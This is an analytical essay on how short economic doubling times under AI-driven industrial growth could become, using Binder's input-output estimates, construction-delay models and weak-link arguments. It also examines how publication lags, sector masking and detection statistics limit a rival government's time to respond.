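# Detection lag and economic doubling times in explosive AI growth

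## Doubling times, delays and what a rival sees

Governments learn about foreign economies late. A statistical office needs weeks or months to collect and release its figures, an intelligence agency needs time to find out what the figures leave out, and ministers need time to agree on what to do. The delay does little harm while economies grow by a few per cent a year. Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could double a country's output in a year, or even in months, and the delay would then matter a great deal.

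Suppose a government receives an accurate report on a foreign economy that doubles every six months, but the figures are a year old. The economy has doubled twice since then and is now four times as large as reported. If the government needs another year to agree on a response and carry it out, the economy will by then be sixteen times as large as reported. Whether a government watching a rival still has time to respond depends on how long the rival's economy takes to double and how long the government takes to notice and act.

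### Output, growth rate and doubling time

Output is the quantity of goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Economists usually measure it as gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of production corrected for inflation. Between rival states the physical quantities matter more: steel, electricity, machine tools, drones. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, works in physical quantities for a further reason. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects that machines able to build more machines would push prices down so far that a total in dollars would mislead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

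The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises over a year. The doubling time, T, is the time in which output doubles at its current growth rate. With T in months, the conversion is

annual growth = 2^(12/T) − 1

An economy that doubles in 24 months grows about 41% a year. Doubling in 12 months is 100% annual growth, in 6 months 300%, and in 3 months 1,500%. Percentages become unwieldy at short doubling times because each halving of the doubling time multiplies the growth rate by more than the previous halving did. Explosive growth, which usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, begins below all of these rates. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used 30% a year as its benchmark, which is a doubling time of about 32 months.

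Published estimates express growth in different ways. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* (2026) uses a continuously compounded rate, so a rate of 1 per year means doubling in about eight months and growing by 172% over the year, not 100%. Many economists' estimates are not growth rates. For example, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists a forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI will raise GDP by 7% after ten years. This is a change in the level of output, equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points a year over the decade. The same list includes a figure of 45% from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, for a world in which AI does every human task. That figure is an annual growth rate, at which output doubles in about 22 months.

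### How much an economy grows during a delay

An economy with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) over a delay of L months, where L/T is the number of doublings during the delay. L is the total delay from the first detectable sign of a surge in output until a response takes effect, but the formula also holds for any shorter period, such as the age of a report.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
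|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 24 months | 41% | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 12 months | 100% | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 300% | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 months | 1,500% | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The factors assume that the doubling time holds steady throughout the delay. If growth is still speeding up, the true factor is larger.

The first row roughly describes the world today. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that pace output doubles in about 23 years. Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* gives the fund's forecasts for the two largest economies as 2.3% for the United States and 4.6% for China, or doubling times of about 30 and 15 years. Under such conditions,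 an old estimate of a rival's strength remains a good one. An analyst in Beijing who uses year-old American figures is wrong by about 2%, and the ratio between the two economies changes by about the same amount in a year. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that if both grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay constant indefinitely.

Those conditions no longer hold in some young industries. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. If that trend held, the 2025 figure would be too low by a factor of four a year later. The Council of Economic Advisers finds that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months. Such growth starts from a small base and can run into limits. Epoch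 AI estimates that a shortage of precision gears currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, only about five doublings above the 2025 level. Explosive growth would mean a comparable pace across a whole economy.

The formula also converts a time lead (how many months one country is ahead of another on the same path) into an output ratio (how many times larger its output is). Binder gives the example of a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year, which leads to four times the output. With a doubling time of six months, the same head start leads to sixteen times the output. At today's American growth rate, it leads to about 5% more output.

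Suppose a surge begins in January with output at 100, output doubles every six months, and figures reach the rival a year late. The following January, the rival sees the starting figure of 100, while true output is 400. In July it sees 200 when true output is 800, and the January after that it sees 400 when true output is 1,600. From the first of these reports on, the reported figure is a quarter of the true one, so a rival that knew the doubling time could multiply by four to estimate current output. But during the first year of the surge, every figure the rival receives dates from before the surge began, so it cannot work out the doubling time from those figures.

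### From the surge to the response

The age of the figures is only part of the delay. After the surging country's output takes off, several things have to happen, mostly one after another, before a rival's response has an effect.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows twelve possible signs of takeoff in *Tracking the economic singularity*, including output growth, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and electricity generation. Two currently show what the lab calls "strong evidence", three show mild evidence and seven are neutral. Overall, the lab finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

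Someone then has to publish the information or collect it. The publication delay is the time between economic activity and the release of figures that describe it, and it varies widely with the kind of figure. The detailed American tables of what each industry buys from every other take years to compile, and Binder, writing in August 2026, had to use the set for 2017. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about 500 times larger than nine-year-old tables showed. Headline GDP figures come out far sooner. If a country publishes nothing, or publishes false figures, intelligence agencies have to collect the information themselves.

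Analysts then have to assess whether an odd reading reflects a surge, an ordinary boom, an error or a deception, and the rival's government has to believe them. The mixed readings on the Stanford list show why assessment takes effort even when the data are public. The detection lag runs from the start of the surge until the rival's government has an assessment it believes.

The decision lag comes next, running from the believed assessment to an authorised response. The implementation lag follows, running from the authorised response to its effect, and its length depends heavily on the response. A government can announce an export ban in a day, but the ban may take much longer to take effect, and building new factories of its own takes longer still.

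The detection lag runs from the start of the surge, while the total delay, L, runs from the first sign that anyone could have detected. Any time between those two points counts only toward the detection lag. It still puts the rival at a disadvantage, because the surging country is already larger when L begins.

A rival's total delay is the sum of its stages, and the surging country's growth compounds throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival needs six months from the first sign to a believed assessment, three months to decide and nine months to carry out its response. If the surging country's economy doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2 during the assessment, 1.41 during the decision and 2.83 during the implementation, or 8 over the full 18 months. At today's American growth rate, it would grow by about 3.5% over the same period. Saving three months at any stage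 would reduce the final factor by the same proportion. A government can also run stages in parallel, for instance by drafting options while analysts still disagree, which shortens the total delay.

### The argument in outline

AI might speed growth by supplying labour, which now limits production. A country can build more factories, but it cannot manufacture the people to staff them. If AI could do human cognitive work and also run robots, machines would do the work, including building more machines, and physical production could compound in what researchers call an industrial explosion. A rival would care because industrial capacity becomes military capacity. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any other in weapons "from artillery shells to drones" while needing few workers or soldiers.

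The case that watching would then come too late rests on four premises.

1. **Doubling could take months.** Estimates for a fully automated economy run from about two years down to the four to eight months of *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, whereas most economists, as Binder acknowledges in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026), expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best.

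2. **Delays are long.** From the first detectable sign to the effect of a response, a rival needs many months, perhaps years.

3. **Delays do not shrink as growth quickens.** In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration": technology speeds up, but human thought and the timetables of institutions largely do not. They imagine the events of the past century running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle on an answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum.

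4. **A rival must wait for evidence.** It cannot, or will not, pay for a serious response to a surge that has not yet shown itself.

The conclusion is that above some growth rate, observing a surge gives a rival no usable time to respond. By the second and third premises, the delay L is large and stays fixed. By the first, the doubling time T could become small, and the surging country's output then grows many times over before any response takes effect. With a delay of 12 months, output grows by a factor of 1.4 if it doubles every two years and by a factor of 16 if it doubles every three months. A given response works only while the surging country's advantage is below some level, the decisive threshold. If the surge crosses that threshold within the delay, the response window closes before the rival can use it.

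The argument depends on the third and fourth premises as much as on the first. If governments could shorten their delays in proportion to the doubling time, L/T would stay the same and faster growth alone would not close the window. A rival that acted on a forecast would start responding before the first sign appeared, so the age of its figures would matter much less.

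## How short AI-driven doubling times could be

Over the past year the American and Chinese economies have grown at about the pace that the International Monetary Fund forecast. American output grew by about 2.2% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, which implies a doubling time of 32 years. The four quarters together are a better guide than the strong third quarter alone. The annualized growth rate was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026); 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026); 2.2% in the second quarter; and 4.3% in the third, according to the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). China's economy was 4.5% larger in the third quarter than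 a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), which implies a doubling time of just under 16 years.

Output of individual products can grow much faster than industrial output as a whole. In the first three quarters of 2026, China made 29% more industrial robots than a year earlier, 40% more lithium-ion batteries and 63% more 3D printing equipment, while its total industrial output rose by 5.3%. At those rates, output of the three products would double in about 33, 25 and 17 months, respectively.

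AI software improves faster still. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) put the doubling time for the efficiency of AI algorithms at a year or less, compared with about two years for computing power per dollar and perhaps one to four years for robot technology. Several other measures of AI double within months. These improvements do not produce equally fast growth in output. Software accounts for only about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that even infinitely productive software would raise output only once, by about 2%. Charles Jones has observed that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Over that period, American income per person kept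 growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870.

For output to double in months, then, AI would have to take over production itself, including the physical part.

### How fast production can copy itself

Binder's estimate starts from the 2017 input-output tables, which record purchases between about 400 American industries. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The economy's methods changed little in those five years, so his accuracy is only mild support for using the tables on an economy without workers.

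Suppose, for example, that an economy has 160 machines. A hundred of them each build one machine a year, and the other sixty generate the power that the builders use. Twelve machines wear out every year, so the stock grows by 88 machines a year, a rate of 88/160, or 0.55. With continuous compounding, the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, which here is about 15 months. The economy can keep growing at this rate only if it adds builders and generators in the same proportion, 100 to 60. If it starts with too few generators, it has to build those first.

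With hundreds of industries the same balance reads

(I − A − D)·x = g·B·x

where x is the list of industry outputs, A the materials and services that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings that each industry needs. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is.) The left side is what remains for expansion. The right side is the new capital that the industries need if they all grow at the rate g. John von Neumann, the mathematician, worked out how to find the largest g that satisfies the equation and the mix of industries that goes with it. That mix leans heavily towards machinery, metals and construction.

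The equation does not include labour, which is why free labour matters so much. Today the extra 88 machines would stand idle for lack of operators, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Once machines can do the work, robots and computer chips become two more industries in the table. Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing is less certain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times the central estimate, the doubling time at today's factory hours rises from about 15 months to just over two years.

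The figures below come from Binder's technical series. They hold technology at its present level, apart from the automation of labour.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing at central cost, today's factory hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, at a national-emergency pace of production | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency pace, costlier mining, construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
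| Factories running 168 hours a week, costlier mining, construction delays | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency pace with mining costs and delays, some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |
| 168 hours a week with mining costs and delays, some output consumed | 0.57 | 15 months |

Binder's headline doubling time of about one year is a fair summary of the first four rows, which assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Competition would push reinvestment up. If two countries of equal size could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the production of the second after two years.

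The result does not depend much on American data, since tables for 18 advanced economies give similar rates. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects its rate to be somewhat higher, because Chinese production uses more labour and AI would make labour cheap.

Raw materials slow growth but don't stop it. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even a large rise in its costs would reduce total output only slightly. Oil is the exception, because building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the reserves. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at their present cost would take closer to two years than one to double.

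### Methods chosen for cheap labour

American firms chose their production methods when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Full automation would reverse both conditions, so Binder recalculates the growth rate assuming that firms use different production methods, still with no new inventions.

A firm without employees needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department. With construction times cut to the fastest that builders have demonstrated, this change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of about nine months. Managers could also bring the average plant closer to the best in its industry. Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billion-fold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine's last decades of service would be worth almost nothing. Factories could also use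 more robots and less fixed machinery. Together, the four changes give a growth rate of 1.28 a year, or a doubling time of six and a half months.

Returning to older production methods could also shorten doubling times. Over seventy years, firms have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. The fastest rate at which American production could copy itself has more than halved since 1947. In Binder's example, once labour is nearly free, a steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment is better for growth than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery. When the model uses the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, for the 97 industries where a comparison makes sense, and also includes most of the changes above, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

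This is how Binder arrives at a central range of 1 to 2 a year for the growth rate, or a doubling time of four to eight months. I read this range as closer to an upper limit on growth with existing technology than to a forecast.

Binder is most confident about removing the facilities that exist only for people. The estimates of how easily firms swap machinery for labour come from small changes in wages, and the model extrapolates them to a fall of more than 90%. The range of four to eight months also assumes that all output is reinvested. If half went to consumption, the range would become eight to sixteen months.

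### The slow first doubling

None of these rates would apply on the day AI became able to do all work, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too few of the machines that make machines. Binder models the shift in the mix of industries with a simplified table of 71 industries. At each moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more, and cannot use more of any good than the economy makes. Consumption stays at today's level, and all remaining output goes into growth.

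Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows slowest of the industries that matter most, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Since all production needs energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single proxy for the size of the economy. The table shows how many years after full automation utilities reach each multiple of today's output, assuming new capital is productive immediately.

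| Scenario | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's factory hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, today's factory hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, round-the-clock production | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Even in the fastest case, energy output does not double in the first two years, and construction delays add to the wait. With round-the-clock production, an average delay of half a year, and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes another 2.3. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings almost no gain because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

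Two possible shortcuts have limited effect. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because people are already using most of them and much of the rest is housing. Spending more at the start shortens the doubling time, but far less than proportionally. In a simpler version of the model, an economy that diverts 13% of GDP into self-copying production doubles in about five years, while one that diverts 0.1% doubles in about twelve.

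In the model, mature automation is available everywhere from the first day, which makes growth too fast. The model also starts from the 2017 economy, which makes growth too slow, because firms would probably have built many robots and data centres by the time AI could do all work. Binder does not say which error is larger. Either way, doubling times of months would come only after several years of slower growth, and those years affect how much warning a rival gets.

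### The limit set by construction time

At high growth rates, the time it takes to build things matters more than how productive they are. Suppose that each unit of capital K produces r units of new capital a year, that the economy reinvests all of it, and that output becomes working capital only after a delay d. The capital that starts work today comes from output produced d years ago, when the stock was smaller:

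dK/dt = r·K(t − d)

If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, then K is proportional to e^(g·t). Putting this into the equation and cancelling e^(g·t) from both sides leaves

g = r·e^(−g·d)

With r = 2 a year and no delay, g would be 2 and the doubling time 4.2 months. With a delay of d = half a year, g has to satisfy g = 2·e^(−g/2), which gives a g of about 1.13 and a doubling time of 7.3 months. The same equation gives the other doubling times below.

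| Productivity of capital, r | No delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 8.3 months | 10.2 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| 2 a year | 4.2 months | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 4 a year | 2.1 months | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 8 a year | 1.0 month | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Making capital eight times as productive makes growth eight times as fast if there is no construction delay, but only 3.4 times as fast if the delay is six months. Better technology therefore shortens doubling times less and less unless it also shortens construction time.

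Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish one in three to six months. The delay in the equation is about half the building time, because builders use materials gradually until just before the factory opens. This suggests a delay of two to three months for structures. Physical limits set a minimum time for some steps, such as hardening concrete and bringing a new chip factory up to an acceptable yield.

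### Acceleration and its upper bound

Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, reach a similar starting speed with cruder methods. They call their work a rough research note and estimate the speed in two ways.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years if all of it went into more capital. Davidson and Hadshar expect superhuman management to cut this by a factor of two to four, and they settle on a year or less after allowing for construction.

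The other way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long a humanoid robot takes to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six ordinary labourers earns about $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, and building them in weeks would be enormously expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering then lowers it to about one year.

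The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory output and factory cost, which is a simplified form of the input-output calculation. Davidson and Hadshar also give less weight to the robot calculation, and at one point they describe the likely initial doubling time as "a few years". The world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double.

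Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how quickly growth would accelerate. If robots become twice as easy to make, the robot population grows twice as fast. In many industries, costs fall by a predictable amount each time production doubles. Halving costs takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole, but only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips, which are an outlier. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot numbers would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the initial doubling time was a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months, so a lead of a given number of months would be worth more at each step.

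Davidson and Hadshar use biology to set an upper bound, and accept days or weeks as the fastest that robot populations could ever double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, and rats take about six weeks in good conditions. These animals show only that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. Nobody has a design for an industrial equivalent. Under the construction equation, doubling every week with a two-month delay would require each unit of capital to produce about 15,000 times its own value in a year. Growth that fast would need production in which nothing takes longer than days to build.

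### Tasks that machines cannot do

Every estimate so far assumes that machines can do all the work that production needs. Jones and Tonetti examine what happens if they cannot. In their model each task is a weak link, meaning that an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. They set it at 0.3, where 1 would mean that no task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

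(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Automating all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, raises output by less than a fifth, while automating 95% of all tasks raises it 3.6-fold. After that, growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

Binder also assumes that people must still do 5% of tasks, but estimates that production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. The estimates differ mainly because Binder assumes that everyone replaced by machines moves to the remaining tasks, whereas the formula above keeps the amount of work on those tasks fixed. How far output could rise before stalling would depend on how quickly workers such as accountants and drivers could retrain as electricians. The lower estimate of 3.6-fold growth still allows nearly two doublings, and 20-fold growth allows more than four.

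Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move, but growth is still slow because automation arrives gradually. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, it passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, a doubling time of about seven and a half years. Growth then explodes shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers are preliminary and rest on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which years, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

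Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) narrows it further to the question of when robots will have general human ability. In this model, weak links limit growth because the people doing the work improve slowly, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) hardly matters once machines do that work. The post predicts such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and estimates that the slower calibration puts the robots in the 2040s or later. This difference in timing accounts for nearly all of the difference in growth.

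The doubling time also depends on which output is measured. Jones and Tonetti's examples of hard-to-automate tasks include running a kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold down GDP but not the production of steel or drones, while a shortage of electricians would hold down both. A rival worried about military strength should therefore care mostly about weak links inside heavy industry, which the economy-wide models do not separate from other weak links. Chip production may be one. Binder doubts it because chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but has not studied the supply chain in detail and concedes that a broad industry category could hide a bottleneck.

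### Regulation and low forecasts

Governments could also choose slower growth. Binder accepts that regulation would delay automation but doubts that it could prevent it, because an automated economy could develop almost anywhere, and a state or country that refused robots would lose the profits to its neighbours. Even an agreement between the United States and China would have to bind all other countries to be effective. This is a reasonable argument that someone would eventually allow rapid growth, but it is weaker support for any particular speed. Binder's fastest figures assume no time is spent on permits and administration, and a country that kept its permit requirements would have a longer construction delay. In the equation above, with r = 2, lengthening the delay from three months to twelve raises the doubling time from 5.9 months to 9.8.

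Many economists do not expect explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel raise the figure to 0.7. Added to current American growth, these gains would shorten the doubling time from 32 years to about 30 or 24. History supports such estimates, since electricity, engines and computers all transformed production without lifting long-run American growth above 2% per person. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires "the vast majority of the weak links to be automated away". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* accepts that an intelligence explosion is coming, but its growth forecast still differs from the explosive ones by orders of magnitude.

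Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* replies that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out a change. Binder objects more specifically that the lowest forecasts in effect assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. On this view, predicting slow growth means predicting that full automation will not happen, and Binder accepts that this prediction may be right. The input-output tables cannot settle whether it is. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

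## What economic statistics would show, and when

A government that wanted to know whether an industrial explosion had begun abroad would look first at published statistics. These are free and cover the whole economy, but they would show an explosion late, for three reasons. Statisticians need time to collect and release their figures. A small sector has little effect on total output, even if it is growing fast. And growth rates vary so much from quarter to quarter that one high figure is weak evidence of an explosion. Faster growth shortens the delay caused by the sector's small size and almost removes the delay caused by quarterly variation, but it doesn't change how long the figures take to publish.

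### Release calendars

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, releases three estimates for each quarter, about 30, 60 and 90 days after the quarter ends. Chinese figures come out sooner, about 15 days after the quarter ends (National Bureau of Statistics of China (NBS), *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the First Quarter of 2026*, 2026), although BEA's *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026) calls its first estimate the timeliest in the world. For the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese release is scheduled for 19 October (NBS, *Regular Press Release Calendar of NBS in 2026*) and the American one for 29 October (BEA, *Release Schedule*).

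Monthly figures come out sooner. The Federal Reserve (2026) publishes American industrial production about 15 days after the month ends, and China releases its industrial output, energy production and investment figures together in the middle of the following month. American trade figures take about five weeks. China's customs agency is faster, and published trade figures for January and February 2026 on 10 March, according to GMT8 Press' *General Administration of Customs* (2026).

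A figure is already old when it appears, because it averages over a whole period. The middle of a quarter is a month and a half before its end, so a figure released a month after the quarter describes activity that is on average 2.5 months old. It remains the newest figure for three more months, by which time that activity is 5.5 months old. The second and third American estimates arrive in between, but they describe the same quarter. The last two columns show the ratio of current output to the published figure if output doubled every three months.

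| Series | Average age at release | Age just before the next release | Output ÷ figure, at release | Output ÷ figure, before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American GDP | 2.5 months | 5.5 months | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Chinese GDP | 2 months | 5 months | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Industrial production, both countries | 1 month | 2 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| American trade | 1.7 months | 2.7 months | 1.5 | 1.9 |

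With a six-month doubling time, the factors are the square roots of these, so output would be 1.3 to 1.9 times the latest American GDP figure.

China's statistics bureau releases December's industrial output in January but publishes no January figure in February. In 2026 the next release came on 16 March, so on 15 March the newest figure was three months old. An economy that doubled every three months would by then have been twice as large as that figure indicated.

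The choice of series matters most at the start of a surge, because a rival does not yet know the growth rate and so cannot use it to correct old figures. If American output began doubling every three months on 1 January, the first GDP figure to cover the surge would appear at the end of April, when output would have grown by a factor of 2.5. January's industrial production figure would appear in mid-February, when output would have grown by a factor of 1.4.

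### The shutdown of 2025

These calendars hold only when statisticians are at work. In autumn 2025, the longest US federal government shutdown on record sent many of them home. According to Treasury & Risk (2026), BEA cancelled its first estimate of third-quarter GDP, which it had planned to publish on 30 October. BEA (2025) announced on 10 December that the first figure would come out on 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended.

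Until that day, the newest American GDP figure covered April to June, so the activity it measured was on average more than seven months old. An economy doubling every three months would have been more than five times as large as the figure showed.

Other series were delayed as well. Industrial production figures for September, normally due in mid-October, came out on 3 December, according to TradingView's *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown*. BEA (2025) moved the October trade figures from 4 December to 8 January. Even after the shutdown ended, BEA (2026) postponed fourth-quarter GDP from 29 January to 20 February. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not produce its full set of consumer prices for October, so BEA replaced the missing prices with the average of September and November. That is reasonable when prices are steady, but the average cannot show a sudden break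 between September and November.

A budget dispute caused this gap. A government that wanted to hide a surge could create a similar gap on purpose, and its rivals would then depend on satellites and secret sources.

### A small sector in a large total

Suppose AI-driven production equals a small fraction s of the rest of the economy, and doubles every T months while the rest stands still. Over one quarter it grows by a factor of 2^(3/T), so it adds

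s·(2^(3/T) − 1)/(1 + s)

to the growth of total output. With a doubling time of six months, the sector grows by 41% a quarter. If it starts at 0.1% of the rest, it adds only 0.04 percentage points to that quarter's growth, which nobody would notice. To add one full percentage point, it has to reach about 2.5% of the rest, or 25 times its starting size. That takes 4.6 doublings, or nearly 28 months. (BEA expresses quarterly growth as an annual rate, so one point a quarter would appear in its releases as about four points.)

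The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times, always starting from 0.1%.

| Doubling time | Size at which the sector adds one point a quarter | Doublings needed | Months needed | Further months until the sector equals the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12.4% of the rest | 7.0 | 167 | 72 |
| 12 months | 5.6% | 5.8 | 70 | 50 |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 4.6 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 months | 1.0% | 3.3 | 10 | 20 |

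Masking thus ends sooner when growth is faster. Halving the doubling time from six months to three cuts the wait by more than half, from 28 months to 10, because a faster-growing sector becomes visible at a smaller size. A larger starting size also shortens the wait. A sector that began at 1% of the rest of the economy instead of 0.1% would skip 3.3 doublings, and with a six-month doubling time it would become visible after eight months.

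Much of this delay does a rival little harm. A sector too small to move GDP cannot outproduce a large foreign economy, and with a six-month doubling time it needs another 32 months after becoming visible to match the rest of its own economy. The danger is greater if the sector specializes. The United States spends roughly 3% of its GDP on its armed forces, so a sector that made only weapons and accounted for 2.5% of GDP would have an output close to the whole defence budget.

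Masking is already happening in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that the companies that build AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But the software industry is only about 2% of GDP. AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far, and the paper attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

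A rival can avoid masking by looking at data for the sector itself. A product whose output doubles every six months stands out at once in its own series, and China publishes such series, including one for the output of industrial robots. But statisticians design their categories around products that already matter. The Federal Reserve tracked American storage batteries with data on lead-acid car batteries until its 2024 revision, when it added lithium-ion production. It did not switch to the 2022 version of the industry classification until November 2025.

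### How many releases it takes

Annualized US economic growth jumped from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then fell to 0.2% by the end of the year, according to figures that Brown charts. Nobody would take either swing as evidence of a takeoff or a collapse.

The first estimates are also imprecise. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first put growth for the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% four weeks later, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than first estimated. That revision was larger than usual, since the first and third estimates differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between 2000 and 2024. The gap widens over the following years as better data arrive. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) puts the average difference between the first and latest estimates at 1.2 points in its text and 1.3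 in its table. Early estimates get the direction of GDP right 95% of the time, but they correctly place growth above, near or below its trend only about 78% of the time.

How long should a careful analyst wait before concluding that growth has really changed? Statisticians study this problem under the name of quickest detection. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the standard procedure in 1954, for factories that wanted to notice when a machine had started turning out faulty goods. The analyst keeps a running score S and updates it with each new figure x:

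S_new = max(0, S_old + log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of seeing the figure x if growth has not changed, and f₁(x) is its probability if growth has moved to a higher rate. The score rises when a figure fits the higher rate better than the old one and falls when it fits worse, though never below zero. When the score passes a set limit, the analyst raises the alarm. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real change.

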